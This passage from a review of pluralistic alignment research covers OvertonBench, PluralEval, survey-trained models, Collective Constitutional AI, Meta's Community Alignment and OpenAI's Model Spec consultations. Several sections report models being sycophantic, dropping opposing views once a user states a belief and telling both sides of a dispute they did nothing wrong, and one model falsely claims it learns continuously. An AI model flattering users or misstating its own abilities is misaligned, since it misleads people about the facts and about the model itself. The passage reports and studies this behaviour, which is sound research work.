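Poole-Dayan and colleagues based their own test, OvertonBench, on whether people felt represented. They recruited a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote a short answer, voted on at least ten answers by other people, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented their view. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. A reply covers a group's view if the group rates it at least 4 on average. A model's score is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions.

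The eight models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. A model that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.17, so the replies typically represented more than one view but missed most of them. Even the best replies from all eight models combined scored only 0.69. The ranking depended heavily on the topic. DeepSeek V3 came last on the 15 political questions and first on the other 45, which covered subjects such as work, religion and family.

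This score counts a group of three people as much as a group of 49. A second version weights each group by its size, and on carbon the two versions differ sharply. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini favored strict rules and represented only the largest group, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.82 weighted. The answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick favored a balanced approach and represented only the three people who wanted one. It also scored 0.33 unweighted, but only 0.05 weighted.

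A reply can therefore sound neutral and still leave nearly everyone unrepresented. Across seven models and the 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to look less neutral in an earlier study of political slant (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models, this could easily be chance. The conflict between coverage and neutrality also seems avoidable. When GPT 5.4 wrote a paragraph for each side in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, it gained approval among conservatives and lost only a little among liberals.

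Human studies like this are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. The ranking of models based on its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the human one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.33 with the predicted ratings and 0.23 with the human ones, a large error given that the human scores ranged only from 0.22 to 0.36.

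OvertonBench's questions don't reveal the user's opinion, but real users often state theirs. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects models' answers in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Their framework, PluralEval, takes 1,200 Reddit threads about economics, politics and personal disputes, splits the comments into single opinions, and groups these into distinct views. It then measures how many of those views a model's answers contain. Models covered fewer views when the prompt revealed the user's belief, leaving out opposing ones.

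Telling the models what the user believed also made them less accurate at predicting what other people think. In one check by Mundada and colleagues, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time after the user stated a belief.

PluralEval measures coverage only roughly. It uses another language model to match answers to views, and that model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 sampled pairs, with most of its errors coming from counting matches too readily. It also pools several answers to the same question, as a peer reviewer of Mundada and colleagues pointed out, although a user normally reads only one. Both features inflate coverage, but neither obviously explains why coverage falls when the user states a belief.

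A model could thus do well on OvertonBench and still tell each user what that user wants to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that researchers should also examine conversations, and check whether a model changes its answer for a good reason or only because the user pushed back. Training may help reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested models on personal disputes told once from each side. A sycophantic model tells both people that they did nothing wrong. The paper's pluralistic training method produced the fewest such errors of the methods it compared.

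### Training a model on survey answers

In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to make a model more distributionally pluralistic. They suggested using survey data, but weren't sure the effect would carry over to new questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Jo trained the model on 70% of the OpinionQA questions to give each option a probability equal to the share of Americans who chose it. The average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.22 before training, and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen.

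Over half of that gain was possible without teaching the model what people think about any particular question. Jo adjusted how evenly the original model spread its probability across the answers, using the same factor for every question, chosen to best fit the public's answers overall. That alone reduced the distance to 0.17. The rest of the gain suggests the model did learn something about what Americans think. Training on one topic also improved the match on nearly every other topic, especially related ones. For instance, training on questions about COVID helped with questions about trust in institutions.

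The side effects were hard to predict. The survey-trained model got worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A second model, which Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, got better at that test but could no longer tell a joke. It gave the setup and stopped before the punchline. Larger models may react differently.

Jo measured the match with the American public as a whole, and a good overall match can hide large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do, so half the population chooses it. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the population exactly, although it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

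Calling a model pluralistic means little unless its developers say whose views it represents. Researchers have done this unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works and found none that both met their criteria and tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

### The charge of value-washing

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a system is superficially pluralistic but serves a single set of values. For example, a company might let users choose an assistant's tone but settle every moral question itself. Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and that promoting it as a universal good contradicts its principles.

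On this view, every pluralistic method involves implicit choices about values. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* sorts these choices into five categories: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. Even for the carbon question, someone had to decide whom to ask, how to group their answers and what counts as being represented.

The best reply is that the three definitions were never meant to settle these choices. Sorensen and colleagues say that they are not deciding whom models should be aligned to, and that each definition suits some uses and not others. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) answer a similar critique by separating the technical problem of getting a model to follow given values from the normative problem of choosing those values. The same technique can serve values chosen by experts or by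 the public, so faulting the technique for being undemocratic is a mistake. Precise definitions also make value-washing easier to expose, because anyone can ask a company which kind of pluralism it means, for which population, and how well its model scores.

The three definitions do more to make pluralistic alignment precise than to settle who has the authority to choose whose views a model represents. A model could satisfy any of them for a population that its developer had no right to choose. Steingrüber and Baum see the appeal of letting the people a system affects decide on its values, since nobody can prove which values are correct. But they doubt that either public input or expert judgement is enough alone, and favour combining the two, with safeguards against any one company monopolising AI.

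## Collective Constitutional AI: training a model on rules chosen by the public

One way to give the public a say over a model's values is to let people write the rules it learns from. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with about a thousand Americans. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that the result is, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles that came from the public.

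Collective Constitutional AI uses Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. The constitution is a list of short instructions, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." In the main stage of training, the model writes two answers to a prompt that invites a harmful response, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. These choices are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant, as in RLHF. Human raters still judge which answers are helpful, but a language model applies the written principles to judge which are harmful. Anyone can read those principles, and a developer can change them without hiring new raters.

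Anthropic's own constitution at the time had 58 principles. Its sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from DeepMind, according to *Living constitutions* (2026).

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample that matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, since pilots without this filter had produced more spam.

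According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants voted through Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation that governments and independent media have used. Each person sees short statements, votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on them, and can add new ones for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

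The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules they thought a constitution could not put into effect, such as a requirement that the AI report illegal activity.

Polis then sorted the voters by how they had voted. It placed people with similar records close together on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm divided the map into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002, so the sizes are best taken as approximate.)

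The researchers chose statements by group-aware consensus. They estimated how likely a random member of each group was to agree with a statement, then multiplied the two probabilities. The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everybody in both does. They accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements were accepted.

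Finally, the researchers merged statements that made the same point, because repeating an idea gives it more weight in training, then rewrote the remaining statements as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles.

### How far the score prevents majority rule

A constitution written by vote could let the majority impose its preferences on everyone else. Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus partly to prevent this. The invented examples below show how it works when the larger group has 65% of the voters.

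| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 76% | 0.45 | Fails |
| 100% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 | Fails |
| 75% | 98% | 83% | 0.74 | Passes |

The second statement has more overall support than the third, but it fails because too many people in the smaller group reject it. With this cut-off, a statement can pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agrees, so either group can block a rule. Two of the starting statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed for lack of consensus between the groups.

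Minorities that do not form a cluster of their own can still be outvoted. Suppose 5% of each of the two groups objects to a rule that everyone else supports. The rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. A small religious minority could be in that position if its members vote like other people on most statements.

Chance also affects which rules get in. Surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, so replacing a few voters could have moved a statement across the cut-off.

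The veto also has a drawback, because it leaves out the questions that divide people. The remaining principles include "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which is easy to support because it doesn't specify which qualities are good. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". But they acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. Some of the agreement is probably due to the statements being vague.

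### What the public's rules changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the prompts, the human ratings for helpfulness and the random seeds.

"Collective Constitutional AI" estimates that the public's constitution and Anthropic's share about half their ideas. The public's constitution emphasises impartiality and accessibility more, such as for people with disabilities. It also more often describes what the AI should do, while Anthropic's more often describes what it should avoid. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The American public's has none, although one of the starting statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives.

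The two models were practically equal on general knowledge, where the public model scored 72.3% and the standard one 72.4%. They scored 85.6% and 85.2%, respectively, on school mathematics.

The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The test uses questions that the given text can't settle, such as which of two people, one old and one young, struggled with a phone. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility. Principles against making claims without good evidence may also have helped, since the right answer to such questions is that one can't tell.

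Human raters also compared the models in conversation and found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harm, the standard model scored 22 Elo points and the public model 0, a gap equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant. Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better.

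More surprisingly, training on the public's rules made the model match the public's opinions slightly less well on OpinionQA. It scored 2 to 3 points lower than the standard model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, with no measurable change in which groups it matched best. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with its principles on impartiality. People may prefer an assistant that keeps out of politics to one that shares their views, and a developer who used OpinionQA as a target would miss that.

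The public model stated facts more readily. When asked whether the moon landings were faked, it explained the evidence that they happened, while the standard model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims.

In other examples, principles had effects that the voters may not have expected. One principle in the public constitution favors the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to tell a scary story about death. Another favors responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed that it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model correctly said that its knowledge was fixed by its training. The public constitution also includes a principle favoring truthfulness, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

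*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who must also apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. When the existing rules and precedents support more than one outcome, a judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy. Constitutional AI leaves similar choices to the model that compares the answers, and the public had no say in how that model weighs one principle against another.

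Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They could have shown participants examples of how a model behaves under a rule, or let them discuss the rules with one another. They never directly tested whether either model follows its constitution, and they chose the example conversations from prompts designed to bring out differences. They trained only one model per constitution, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Although they tried to keep their own views out, they decided what to delete, how many ideas to accept and how to word them.

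### Ratings from people in five countries

Another way to involve the public is to have a wider range of people rate a model's answers. This avoids vague principles, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that recruiting more varied raters is not enough, because raters can only choose between the answers they see.

The team, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose between four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama model. The team chose the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. For most prompts, these values came from the two axes of the World Values Survey map, which run from traditional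 to secular and from survival to self-expression. In all five countries the average preference was near the middle of the map, but many people leaned clearly towards each of its four corners.

When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their average scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner, and they aligned with only 41% of human preferences. The researchers calculated this figure by taking the models' lowest score on each axis and counting the people at or above both. It is therefore a rough measure of how many people are on the models' side of both axes, and does not show how well any answer suited them. This pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

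This sameness limits what a model can learn from ratings. Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of those, and the model never learns that a religious answer would have been better. When models wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values.

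The remedy is to instruct one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the shares to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction didn't name the values.

They also tested whether training on such sets could move a model towards any one of the four kinds of value. Models fine-tuned on independently written answers, even answers from 21 different models, expressed the chosen value better than the original model about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers did so about 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows that models can learn the values from varied sets, but not yet that people like the resulting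 models more.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Constitutional AI may need the same remedy, since it also involves choosing between answers that a model has written. A principle can't have much effect if both answers ignore it. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for both models, and suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

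### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic used at least one of the public's rules to train a commercial model. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added a principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, telling Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic says this lowered the model's stereotype bias. Most of the constitution's other principles were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023.

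In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), whose lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. It runs to 79 pages, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, which often fail to anticipate new situations. This approach may reduce conflicts between principles, but it makes public input harder to add. A vote on Polis produces short, separate rules, and there is no obvious way to vote on a long argument whose parts depend on one another.

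Few other people have had a chance to vote on such rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found only one step towards public participation in Constitutional AI, and it was limited to US citizens.

Pourdavood (2026) argues in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that a constitution written by a small group from one culture could make a model's cultural bias worse. Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely. Its answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages.

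That last result is less extreme than it sounds. Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. But a national average can reach 10 only if everyone answers 10, so any person who gives that answer is also "beyond" every country. In the country that averaged 9.02, 10 was probably the most common answer.

Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, for example from a parent whose son has just come out as gay. Adding that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, such as Egypt or Sweden, left the values in Claude's advice unchanged in three-quarters of the comparisons. This may not be a fault, because a parent in Egypt who asks for advice has not asked for the average Egyptian opinion and may want a different one.

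The study offers little evidence that the constitution is responsible. It did not compare Claude with a version trained without a constitution, and Pourdavood acknowledges that the training text and human feedback may contribute. Both models it tested, Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, came out before the 2026 constitution. The argument about who writes the constitution still holds without this evidence, though. The American public's omission of non-Western perspectives suggests that a vote in one country would not solve the problem.

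OpenAI has consulted people in more countries. Its counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to read English. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

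The 80% partly reflects the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data, which OpenAI warns probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The company adopted some of the changes based on the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. It updated its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI did not check with the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

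The participants had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and OpenAI released these criteria in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the dataset. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, the model should avoid religious commentary under one criterion and include the Islamic context under another. The core version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen by their average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. Averaging, unlike group-aware consensus, does not let a smaller group block a criterion.
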